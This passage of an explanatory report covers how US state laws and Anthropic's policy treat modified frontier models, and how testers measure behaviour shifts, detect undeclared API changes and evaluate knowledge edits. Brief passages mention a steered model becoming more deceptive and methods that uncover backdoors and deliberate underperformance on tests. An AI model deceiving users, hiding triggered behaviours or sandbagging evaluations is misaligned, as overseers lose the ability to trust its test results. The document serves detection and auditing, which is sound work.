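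The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the bill's earlier March 2024 version, describes fine-tuning as training a model "with new data". Unlearning might not have met that definition, because a forget set often comes from the original training data. The final bill's wording, "additional data", fits somewhat better, because unlearning runs the original data through the model again.

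The March draft also counted a hazardous capability even if it would appear only after outside experts fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model, so a developer could not have relied on unlearning that those experts could reverse. A relearning test checks whether unlearning can be reversed, but SB 53 does not require one.

### How New York and Illinois differ from California

New York and Illinois copied most of SB 53's wording on modified models. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same 10²⁶ threshold and the same phrase "other material modifications". They also require a report for a substantially modified version and leave large developers to explain how they identify one. All three laws define a model weight the same way. The laws differ mainly in how much detail developers must give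 and who checks it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| What a framework describes | How the developer "approaches" each matter | "In detail" how it "handles" each matter | How the developer "approaches" each matter |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
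| Outside influence on the developer's test | Yearly state review, but only of other definitions | A state office can make rules | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |

New York's wording is slightly stricter because it requires a detailed description of how the developer handles modifications. A developer might meet California's requirement by explaining in its framework that senior staff judge each modification case by case, but it would be harder to call that a detailed description. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also make rules implementing the law, and could use them to clarify when a steered or edited model is substantially modified. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update three definitions, including "frontier model" but not "substantially modified".

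New York's governor signed the original law in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original also covered models made by distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, if the computing cost exceeded $5 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra. The amended law drops that rule but requires a transparency report, a general requirement that covers substantial modifications. The original had no equivalent, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

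Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This list does not include companies that alter the weights. But New York defines a frontier developer in the same words as California, so a company making a low-compute edit to someone else's model probably falls outside New York's law too.

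The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports, but, unusually, its duty to publish a framework starts a year later. The clause on transparency reports sets no later date, so for most of 2027 a developer may have to report substantially modified versions in Illinois without an Illinois framework explaining how it identifies them. A large developer would probably use its California framework instead.

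The Illinois audits could make the developer's own test more demanding. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check that it complies with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports. The auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents, and must describe any material failure to comply. An auditor could ask why a company published no report after a weight edit, and the company would need its record of the change to answer. Illinois also requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, which would make it easier to compare a model's results before and after an intervention.

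In Illinois, giving a third party a model mainly for research does not count as deployment. The exceptions in California and New York mention only development and evaluation, so a developer that gave outside scientists a steered model to study would be more clearly exempt in Illinois.

In both New York and Illinois, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Developers therefore have a reason to keep their tests for substantial modification vague, since a precise test exposes them to more risk.

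### What triggers a new assessment at Anthropic

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic said that its Frontier Compliance Framework would serve as its compliance document for that law and other regulations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Its legal test of substantial modification would therefore be in the compliance framework. Anthropic has also proposed a federal rule under which developers would update their system cards when they substantially modify a model, but its published outline does not define substantial modification.

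Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. This trigger for a new risk assessment depends on elapsed time, so an intervention on a model neither sets it off nor delays it.

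Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already publicly analysed. For a model used only inside the company, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated AI research than the models it has already analysed.

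A change to safeguards does not trigger an immediate assessment. Anthropic commits either to keep its practices in line with the latest Risk Report or to track noteworthy changes and report them, generally in a later report. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. None of these triggers uses a compute figure.

The main sections of the policy do not define a substantially modified model or mention weight editing, activation steering or unlearning as changes that require a new assessment. They describe modified weights mainly as a security problem, such as an attacker or employee altering a model without permission. How the policy applies to an authorised intervention therefore depends on its general triggers.

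Unlearning hazardous knowledge should not make a model more capable, so it would not trigger a separate analysis. A weight edit that corrects facts would rarely trigger one either. Steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning could in principle trigger one, since Sinii and colleagues' vectors greatly improved some models' maths scores. But Anthropic would compare the modified model with the most capable models it has already analysed, so even a large improvement to a weaker model might not be enough.

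The capability trigger also does not cover changes in propensity. Suppose Anthropic steered a public model to follow instructions more readily, and the model became more likely to deceive its users. Its capabilities would be the same, so the trigger for public models would not apply. If the company used the steered model only internally, the trigger for internal models could apply, because it depends on the risk of misalignment. The policy could therefore require a faster public analysis of the internal version than of the public one, even though fewer people use the internal version.

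The regular Risk Report would eventually cover the public model, but possibly not for about seven months. A report can describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later, so a modified model released just after the first report's cut-off date could go unreported until the second. SB 53, by contrast, requires the transparency report by the time of release if the modification is substantial.

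Capability triggers also depend on judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the thresholds in an earlier version of the policy, but acknowledged that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Small interventions are likely to make these judgements harder, because each may change a model too little to be clearly significant, even if their combined effect is larger.

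Other large developers write their own frameworks, and the state laws do not require them to use the same test, so the same edit could need a new report at one company but not another. Someone approving a change to a frontier model should start with the developer's legal compliance framework, since a voluntary policy may have different triggers. If the framework does not address the technique, the safest course is to compare the changed model's behaviour with the results in the last published report and record the reasons for the decision before release.

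## Measuring whether the changed model behaves differently

Whatever the rules require for a given change, someone has to measure how far the changed model's behaviour has moved from that of the version in the last safety report. The most detailed official work on this is a study by Pacchiardi and colleagues on when a modified general-purpose model should count as a new one. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, published it in October 2025 as one of six studies by outside experts, and it does not state the Commission's position.

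### Which changes count as changes to the model

Pacchiardi and colleagues count unlearning as an alteration of the model, along with fine-tuning, pruning (deleting weights) and quantisation (storing weights at lower precision). They class "model steering from activations" as a system-level technique, along with ways of sampling answers. A new file format, different chips or faster algorithms cannot change behaviour as long as the results stay identical. The study's list of alterations is not meant to be complete and omits weight editing, but the study elsewhere includes knowledge editing, with fine-tuning and unlearning, among methods whose effects developers generally cannot foresee.

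The study's entry for steering also fits poorly with its list of fine-tuning methods. The list includes BitFit, which trains only a model's bias terms, so a vector found by gradient descent would count as a system-level technique if the inference code adds it, but as the product of fine-tuning if it is saved as a bias in the weights file. The list also includes prefix tuning, even though that method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains vectors that the software inserts at certain layers. A trained steering vector works in much the same way.

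The sorting matters little if testers measure behaviour anyway, since two versions with identical outputs get identical scores. But it would do harm if testers used it to decide which changes to measure, because they would skip steered models. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a companion study by the same four researchers (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), argues, however, that anyone judging whether a model is general-purpose should also consider the system-level components that influence its capabilities. By that reasoning, a developer who always runs a model with a steering vector should test it with the vector switched on.

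### Comparing capability profiles

The first of the study's two direct measures compares capability profiles, which rate a model in four areas: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. Burden and colleagues chose these from a list of 14 abilities to reduce testing. The ratings come from a procedure called Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe). Evaluators use written rubrics to rate how much of each ability a test question demands, then look at how the model's success rate falls as the demand rises. Roughly speaking, a model rated 3 in reasoning correctly answers half the questions that demand reasoning at level 3.

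Suppose an unlearning run changes a model's profile from (3.0, 3.2, 2.8, 3.1) to (2.9, 3.2, 2.7, 2.4). The tester can add up the differences or take the largest one:

Sum: 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.9

Largest: 0.7

Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend the sum because it includes every ability and because successive changes add up, as long as none reverses an earlier one. If a later edit brought reasoning back to 3.1, the two steps would add up to 1.6, but the final model would be only 0.2 away from the original. A developer who edits a model every month should therefore measure its distance from the last fully tested version as well as from the previous month's version.

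For safety, the largest difference is often more useful than the sum, because a sum of 0.9 can come from one serious change or from four small ones that are mostly noise. Neither number shows direction, so a model that gained 0.7 in reasoning would get the same score as one that lost 0.7. A developer should therefore record all four differences.

### Comparing answers question by question

The second measure compares the two models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. It uses Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA), from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which developed the score to study what happens when one AI model grades or helps to train another. The formula is

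κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

To get the observed agreement, c_obs, the tester multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to the same option, adds the products for all the options, and averages over the questions. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach by chance:

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (n − 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and n is the number of options, if it is the same for every question. Suppose both averages are 0.6, each question has four options, and the observed agreement is 0.55. Then

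c_exp = 0.36 + 0.16/3 ≈ 0.413

κ = (0.55 − 0.413) / (1 − 0.413) ≈ 0.23

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would. A score of 1 requires both models to put all their probability on the same option every time.

That upper limit can mislead before-and-after comparisons, because an unchanged model need not score 1 against itself. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to the correct option on every question and divides the rest equally among the other three. Its observed agreement with an exact copy is 0.6² + 3 × 0.133² ≈ 0.413, the same as the expected agreement, so the score is 0. A rule that classified a model as new if it scored below 0.5 would classify the copy as new. The tester should score the original against itself and use the result as the baseline. A simpler version of CAPA uses only the option each model picks, which avoids the problem, but Pacchiardi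 and colleagues report that it predicts practical effects less well.

The two measures can give conflicting results. An altered model may answer many individual questions differently but still get the same share right at each level of difficulty, which leaves its profile unchanged. Or it may improve sharply on the hardest questions and answer the rest as before, so that the average difference in answers is small but the capability rating rises.

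### Why the study prefers profiles and sets no threshold

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles mainly because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by the wide range of tasks they can perform. Comparing answers covers only the questions tested, so it would need either a narrow focus or an impractically large set of benchmarks. Profiles also predict performance on unfamiliar tasks, and evaluators could reuse them when deciding whether a model is general-purpose.

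This reasoning suits the legal question better than the safety question. Someone checking a weight edit usually wants to find narrow changes, such as a wrong answer about a drug dose, which a profile hides by averaging. The four areas also describe general thinking skills, so an unlearning run that removed only knowledge of dangerous viruses might barely change them, although it would change the results that matter most in a safety report. The study accepts that answer-by-answer comparison is better for changes within a chosen domain.

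It sets no threshold for either measure. Pacchiardi and colleagues regard that as a choice for policymakers, who would need to know how many altered models would count as new under each possible threshold. The researchers did not have that information.

They also outline how to test proxies that are easier to measure, such as compute or the "strength" of an alteration. Researchers would apply one method at many settings to several models and measure how much each profile changed. For quantisation, they might store the weights at 8, 6 and 4 bits. However, the same amount of compute can have very different effects, because removing a skill is much easier than adding one. For steering, the obvious proxy is the strength of the vector, but Hewitt's four-task vector suggests that strength may not predict the kind of change.

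### What capability profiles leave out

Steering often aims to change what a model tends to do while leaving its abilities intact. A vector that makes a model more likely to take risks with a customer's money could leave all four ratings unchanged. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities, and hence its risks, can change this way, but they leave measuring propensities to future work.

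Some of that work now exists. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from the observation that more of a capability generally helps, whereas too much or too little of a propensity can both cause mistakes. In one of their examples, a model has to choose the pot with more money, and it has a preference for red. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. Each question therefore has a range of propensity levels, from b_l to b_u, within which the model is likely to succeed:

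P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − b_l)) × σ(a(b_u − θ))

Here θ is the model's propensity, σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, a sets how sharp the limits are, and A scales the peak to 1. The evaluator looks for the θ that best fits the model's pattern of right and wrong answers.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used system prompts to push twelve models to seven levels of each of four propensities, including risk aversion. They asked easy questions so that ability would not limit the results. In most cases, the measured and intended levels had a correlation of at least 0.9. The prompts did not change the models' weights, and a steering vector could plausibly cause shifts of similar size. Propensity ratings also slightly improved predictions of which questions a model would get right on unfamiliar benchmarks, by 0.019 on average on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

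In October 2026, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, by Romero, Li and colleagues, extended the method to 28 propensities with 8,376 multiple-choice questions. One language model wrote the questions, each with an intended range, and another rated them without seeing that range. The two models' ranges matched exactly on 30.5% of the questions and were within one level at both ends on 83.2%. The labels are therefore rough, but these errors matter less when a developer asks two versions of a model the same questions than when it relies on a single rating. The battery covers conformity, agreeableness and Machiavellianism but has no scale for refusing dangerous requests, so developers still need separate tests for that.

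### Testing whether an API serves the declared model

A customer or regulator often cannot run both versions of a model. They may only be able to send requests to the provider's servers through an API, and they first need to know whether the API serves the declared model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a statistical question of whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model.

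Their test collects answers to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted copy, and counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 15 of 50 positions on average, two from the API match at 16, and an answer from the API matches one from the trusted copy at 14. The estimated distance is 15 + 16 − 2 × 14 = 3. If both sources served the same model, the distance would be close to zero. To check whether a distance of 3 could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count how often the distance is at least that large.

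With 25 prompts and 10 answers to each, the test detected quantised or watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of trials. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues conclude that the effects of full fine-tuning are hard to confine to one kind of text. They also audited 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models (each a single model at a single provider) in summer 2024, for less than $1 per audit, and found that 11 served something different from the weights Meta had published.

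Later tests need fewer requests or make different demands on the tester. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each of 100 ordinary prompts to the API once and check where its answer ranks among 100 answers to the same prompt from a local copy of the model. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. Using ordinary prompts makes it harder for a dishonest provider to recognise the test and send those requests to the genuine model.

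Two other tests check for changes over time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) sends the single letter "x" and records the log probabilities the API reports for the answer's first token. Only 23% of the endpoints reached on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned these numbers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) needs only the answers. It searches for prompts on which two first tokens are almost exactly tied in probability, so that the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other even at the least random setting. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie.

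The table compares the four tests. A test's AUC is the chance that it scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test | What the tester needs | Answers per test | Known changes | Commercial endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Answers from a trusted copy or an earlier date | 250 | Detected in a median of 77.4% of trials | 11 of 31 differed from Meta's weights |
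| Rank-based uniformity | A local copy of the model | 100 | Detected hidden jailbreak prompts, missed 8-bit quantisation in two of three models | Llama 3.2 3B differed at both providers tested |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities from the API | 10 of one token | AUC 0.92 | 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints in about four months |
| Near-tied prompts | Earlier answers from the same API | 15 of one token | AUC 0.90 | Changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days |

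These figures come from different models and different kinds of change, so they can't be used to rank the tests. The results on commercial endpoints are also harder to confirm than laboratory results. A public changelog directly confirmed one of the eight changes found with near-tied prompts. In that case, the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. In the log-probability tracking study, the researchers asked four providers about suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details.

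The largest discrepancies come from unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited three services that sell indirect access to well-known models. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprinting test, which matches answers to a library of known models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% on medical exam questions through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. On endpoints the researchers built themselves, where they knew the true model, model equality testing wrongly flagged 4.67% of honest cases and missed 18.67% of substitutions, so an endpoint that passes may still be serving a different model.

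### Whether these tests could reveal undeclared steering

The experiments behind these tests covered fine-tuning, quantisation, hidden prompts and similar changes, but not activation steering. However, adding a constant vector to the activations at every token is equivalent to changing the model's biases, and the most sensitive tests can often detect a single step of full fine-tuning. They should therefore detect most constant vectors strong enough for users to notice, if the tester has answers from the unsteered model for comparison.

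Having an unsteered version of the model to compare against is often the hardest condition to meet. Outsiders have none if the provider has never published the model's weights and has steered it since release. Tests can also easily miss steering that applies only part of the time. A vector that the software adds only to medical questions would not affect the answer to the prompt "x", and the two tests that read only the first token would miss a vector added only after that token.

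A test that detects a change in behaviour does not identify the cause. New chips, a different system prompt or a software update can change a model's answers. Zhu and colleagues found that model equality testing flagged one provider's Mistral model in every trial because its API left out the space at the start of each answer. Once they restored the space, the test flagged the model in about 21% of trials. A dishonest provider can also hide a real change. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes providers that recognise benchmark questions and treat them differently, or that mix answers from the declared model with answers from a substitute.

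An auditor can learn much more if the provider cooperates. *DiFR* (2025) compares the provider's output with that of a trusted reference using the same random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in sampling. This lets the auditor compare individual tokens instead of overall patterns. If the declared weights, run without a steering vector, repeatedly give tokens that differ from the provider's, the provider has to explain what else its software is doing.

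Asking a model whether it is being steered is not a substitute for measuring its behaviour. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), models that had not been fine-tuned for the task rarely beat chance at detecting steering. After fine-tuning, the best model detected it 95.5% of the time with no false alarms, but Llama 3 8B detected it only 43.3% of the time. A provider could use such a fine-tuned model internally to detect unauthorised steering vectors, but an outside auditor cannot fine-tune the model behind someone else's API.

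### The case for and against relying on behaviour alone

A purely behavioural rule would classify a change by how differently the model acts afterwards, regardless of how the developer made the change. Its main attraction is that it treats equivalent changes alike. A steering vector in the inference code and the same vector saved as a bias are classified the same way, as are a closed-form edit and a fine-tuning run that produce the same weights. The rule also covers changes that need almost no compute, which the EU's one-third criterion misses. It is also based directly on the behaviour that users and regulators care about, which compute only helps to predict.

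The main objection to behavioural testing is that testers see only the behaviour their prompts bring out. A model can act normally until a particular phrase or topic appears, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never use it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) instead fine-tunes a second model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on harmless prompts. The second model is not trained on prompts that trigger hidden behaviour, so the two models' activations diverge sharply on those prompts. The method found backdoors, deliberate underperformance on tests and censorship of particular topics, but it requires access to the suspect model's activations.

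Ordinary tests can also understate a tendency that is not hidden. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) uses steering to shift a model's internal representation of gender and checks whether its decisions change. In credit-scoring and judicial tasks, this revealed substantial bias in most of the models, while tests that only reworded the input often showed little or none. Testers cannot list every word that hints at gender, so tests based on wording are always incomplete.

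A behavioural rule also has practical problems. Developers cannot know the result before making the change, so the rule gives them little help in planning. Whoever chooses the prompts can influence the result, and a company with a deadline has a reason to choose prompts that are unlikely to show a difference. Almost any change will also produce a statistically detectable difference, so someone still has to decide how large a difference matters.

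These objections are stronger against using behaviour as the only legal test than against using it to decide whether old safety results still hold. Behavioural testing has no good substitute for that decision, because the old results are themselves measurements of behaviour. Testers still need a record of the method to decide what to test. If the record shows that a vector switches on for medical questions, they can include such questions in the test.

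### Choosing how much to test again

Repeating every safety test after every small edit would be too expensive for most developers, and they would probably edit less or test carelessly. No law discussed so far sets a scale for re-testing. The evidence above supports one along these lines:

| Situation | What to run again |
|---|---|
| The developer expects no change, for example after saving a constant vector as a bias | A comparison of log probabilities on varied prompts. If they match up to rounding, the old results still apply |
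| A narrow change, such as one edited fact | Tests of the fact and related facts, refusal tests, and a sample from each earlier safety test |
| A change that affects most inputs, such as constant steering, unlearning or thousands of edits | Capability and propensity profiles, and every safety test that the last report relied on |
| The original came close to a limit in the last report | All the tests for that limit, however small the change |
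| A series of small changes | A comparison with the last fully tested version, and a full re-test once the total difference passes a limit set in advance |

The developer should move a change to a more demanding row as soon as any result shifts unexpectedly. The tester first has to run the unchanged model twice to see how much its results normally vary. It also helps to decide before testing how large a shift to accept, because it is easy to find reasons to accept a result after seeing it.

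Sample size matters most for rare failures. A short re-test can rule out a large weakening of safeguards but not a small one. Suppose the original model refused 98% of dangerous requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 88%, at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about 100 requests for each version. Detecting a fall to 95% takes nearly 600. If the edited model refuses all of 300 requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, which may be too high for a service that receives millions of requests.

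For a steered model, the tester should repeat these checks at every steering strength users can select, or at least at both ends of the range and several points between. The prompts should include some that switch on any conditional vector and some that should leave it off.

The looping fix from the introduction shows why the size of a change is a poor guide to how much testing it needs. The fix took very little compute, but it altered weights that the model uses for every input, so it belongs in the third row. Besides maths, the developer should test tasks where repetition is correct, such as song lyrics, long tables and code with many similar lines, because an edit that suppresses looping could damage those first. The developer should also repeat the refusal tests, even though the engineer did not intend to change how the model responds to dangerous requests.

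## Checking that a weight edit worked and broke nothing else

Even when an edit changes only one fact, asking the model one question isn't enough to show that it worked. Suppose a developer has used ROME to change a model's answer for the location of the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris. Researchers usually check such an edit with five scores, whose names vary from paper to paper.

| Check | Usual name of the score | Example | Desired result |
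|---|---|---|---|
| Does the edit hold? | Reliability or efficacy | Where is the Space Needle? | Paris |
| Does it survive rewording? | Generalization | In which city would a tourist find the Space Needle? | Paris |
| Are unrelated facts unchanged? | Locality or specificity | Where is the Golden Gate Bridge? | San Francisco, as before |
| Do logical consequences follow? | Portability | Which country is the Space Needle in? | France |
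| Is general ability intact? | Capability | Exam questions, maths, translation | The same accuracy as before |

The first two scores are the percentage of edits for which the model gives the new answer. Locality is the percentage of answers to unrelated questions that stay the same, and portability is the percentage of questions depending on the new fact that the model answers correctly. Capability is the average accuracy on general benchmarks such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

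Two papers can use the same name for different tests. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* that CounterFact, a test set of deliberately false facts, counts an edit as successful if the new answer is merely more probable than the old one. If the edited model gave the new answer, "Paris", a probability of 3% and the old answer, "Seattle", 2%, the edit would pass, although the model would probably say neither. ZsRE, a set of factual questions, requires the model to produce the new answer.

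Locality also has two definitions. *KLOD* (2026) measures how often the edited model agrees with the original, while other studies compare the edited model's answers with the correct ones. The second definition is hard to interpret without a baseline, because the original model also makes mistakes.

### How the testing method changes the result

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that six editing methods did far worse under realistic conditions than in earlier tests. The methods were MEMIT, MEND, an improved version of ROME, a fine-tuning method called FT-M, and two methods that store new facts in added components, GRACE and WISE. The researchers combined 19,249 questions from three existing question-answering datasets into one called QAEdit. For each of three language models, they edited in the correct answers to the questions it had answered wrongly. Every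 edit started from a fresh copy of the model, so damage from one edit could not carry over to the next.

On QAEdit, the edits averaged 95.6% reliability under the usual tests but 38.9% under realistic testing. The paper highlights the figure for Llama 2 alone, which was 38.5%. Reliability also fell from about 96% to 43.8% on ZsRE and 55.7% on CounterFact, so QAEdit's new questions were not the main cause of the drop.

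One cause is teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer while the model predicts each next one. In ordinary use, the model continues from its own earlier tokens. Suppose the target answer for the Space Needle's location is "Paris, France" but the model would have said "Seattle". The tester marks the first token wrong but then supplies "Paris", and the model easily continues with a comma and "France". It scores two out of three without having learned the new location.

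Yang and colleagues separated this cause from three others in controlled experiments on Llama 3 8B with 3,000 QAEdit questions. The table shows reliability in per cent as the test becomes more realistic. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Test | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test with teacher forcing | 98.5 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 90.8 |
| Instructions come before the question | 93.0 | 90.7 | 93.7 | 83.8 |
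| The model continues from its own words | 85.1 | 78.6 | 80.0 | 59.2 |
| A second model judges the answer, replacing a count of matching tokens | 78.3 | 70.4 | 75.1 | 48.2 |
| The model decides when to stop | 55.6 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 10.8 |

For all four methods, the largest drop came from the last change. The usual test cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hides anything the model would say after that. Past that point, edited models often repeated the answer, drifted to another subject or contradicted themselves. One correctly gave the date of April Fools' Day as "April 1st", then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". Users see the whole answer, including the faulty ending, even if a developer could argue that the edit itself worked.

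Newer editors do better, but they still score lower without teacher forcing. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, tested three of them on 1,000 ZsRE facts in Llama 3 8B. Without teacher forcing, reliability fell from 96% to 78% for AlphaEdit, from 94% to 73% for RLEdit and from 90% to 59% for UltraEdit. The unedited model scored 46% with teacher forcing and 18% without it, which means that a model can get much of its score on the usual teacher-forced test without being edited.

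They then asked the models to choose between the old and new answers. The unedited model chose the new answer 34% of the time, AlphaEdit's model 79%, and the other two only 42% and 37%. Gu and colleagues conclude that many edits teach a model to produce the new words without replacing what it had stored. The editing methods were also not optimised for multiple-choice questions, which could explain part of the gap. Either way, a user who asks about the Space Needle in another format may still get "Seattle".

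Researchers have only partly adopted the stricter tests. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) makes free generation a core measure, but *KLOD* and *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) still use teacher forcing. Someone who reads that an editing method succeeds 95% of the time should therefore check how the researchers generated the answers.

### Whether logical consequences follow

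If the Space Needle is in Paris, it is also in France, its visitors pay in euros, and it is no longer a Seattle landmark. Researchers call such consequences of an edit ripple effects. There is little reason to expect ROME to produce all of them, because its formula changes the output for the key that represents the Space Needle, while a question about Seattle's landmarks mainly uses the key for Seattle. The edited model could easily place the tower in both cities.

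Neither of the re-tests above measured ripple effects. Yang and colleagues left them out because they involve reasoning, and Gu and colleagues didn't use MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions that combine several facts, because they considered it too small. The low success rates therefore don't count edits that hold but have no wider effect as failures.

In a stress test reported in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026), researchers forced an unedited model to begin its answer with a new fact and then let it continue freely. The model went on to contradict the new fact and return to the old one. The test imitates the most superficial edit possible, so real edits may do better, but the result suggests checking long answers as well as short ones. For example, after an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, a developer could ask the model to plan a day trip there and check whether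 the directions lead to Paris.

### Whether general ability is intact

An edited model can pass the first three checks even after losing most of its other abilities. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to two models. Three of the five combinations of model and method fell to about 25% on MMLU, the level of guessing. These were AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5 7B, and MEMIT and an aggressively tuned LoRA on Mistral 7B. Edit success stayed at 100% throughout, and locality looked normal. Anand used the methods' published settings but estimated the matrix C from 20,000 samples instead of 100,000, which may have made AlphaEdit and MEMIT less stable.

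MMLU can also miss damage. A more cautiously tuned LoRA left the Qwen model's score unchanged at 62.75%, but the model became worse at judging which documents to believe, even on unedited facts. When Anand gave it a correct, an outdated and a deliberately misleading document for each question, its accuracy was 47%, down from 59% before editing. MEMIT lowered accuracy to 45%, with only a small loss on MMLU. Every question came with conflicting documents, so the drop in ordinary use would probably be smaller. A company whose model answers from retrieved documents should still test that ability directly after a large batch of edits.

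### Damage from many successive edits

A developer who corrects facts every week makes new edits on top of earlier ones. Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 QAEdit edits one at a time and then tested all of them under realistic conditions. Average reliability was 9.3%. FT-M, the fine-tuning method, scored 40.5%, but ROME and MEMIT scored 0.2% or less. In a smaller experiment with MEMIT, new edits overwrote earlier ones, and each new batch worked less well than the last.

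Two later studies link the collapse to changes in the weights. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) finds that a model's general abilities depend heavily on a few dominant directions in its weight matrices, which repeated edits gradually distort. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) tracks the weight norm, a measure of the overall size of the numbers in a matrix. With one MEMIT variant, the norm jumped at around 6,000 edits, when language understanding and edit success fell sharply. Larger weights can produce larger keys and larger gaps between old and target values, so each edit can make the next one bigger. The norm takes seconds to compute, so it is a useful warning sign between full tests.

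Newer editing methods try to limit this growth or to reproduce the weights that one large batch of edits would have produced. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) and *HiEdit* (2026) report good results after 10,000 edits or more. The table shows where damage appeared and how many edits the newer methods handled.

| Method | Number of edits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT on Llama 3, in batches of 100 | About 1,000 | Edit success and general ability start to fall rapidly, with almost total collapse by 2,000 |
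| MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two others, in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* | Up to 4,000 | General ability falls to near zero |
| Older editors, in *HiEdit* | About 5,000 | General ability declines sharply |
| MEMIT variant that takes account of earlier edits | About 6,000 | Weights grow sharply and accuracy falls |
| HiEdit | 10,000 | Close to the unedited model on most tasks |
| Editor equivalent to a single batch | 10,000 | Language understanding preserved |
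| Editor with norm anchors | 20,877 | Most tasks stable, one noticeably worse |

The results for the newer editors come from the researchers who developed them. AlphaEdit was also designed to withstand repeated edits, but in Anand's test it failed on Qwen2.5 after 1,000 edits. A model developer should therefore find the safe number of edits for its own model and not rely on a published limit.

Making the opposite edit is also an unreliable way to undo an edit. Gu and colleagues used AlphaEdit to insert 1,000 facts, replace them with false ones, and then insert the original facts again. In the multiple-choice test, the model chose the intended answer 79% of the time after the first round of edits but only 57% after the third. A developer who wants to undo an edit should restore the saved weights instead.

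### Whether edits survive later fine-tuning

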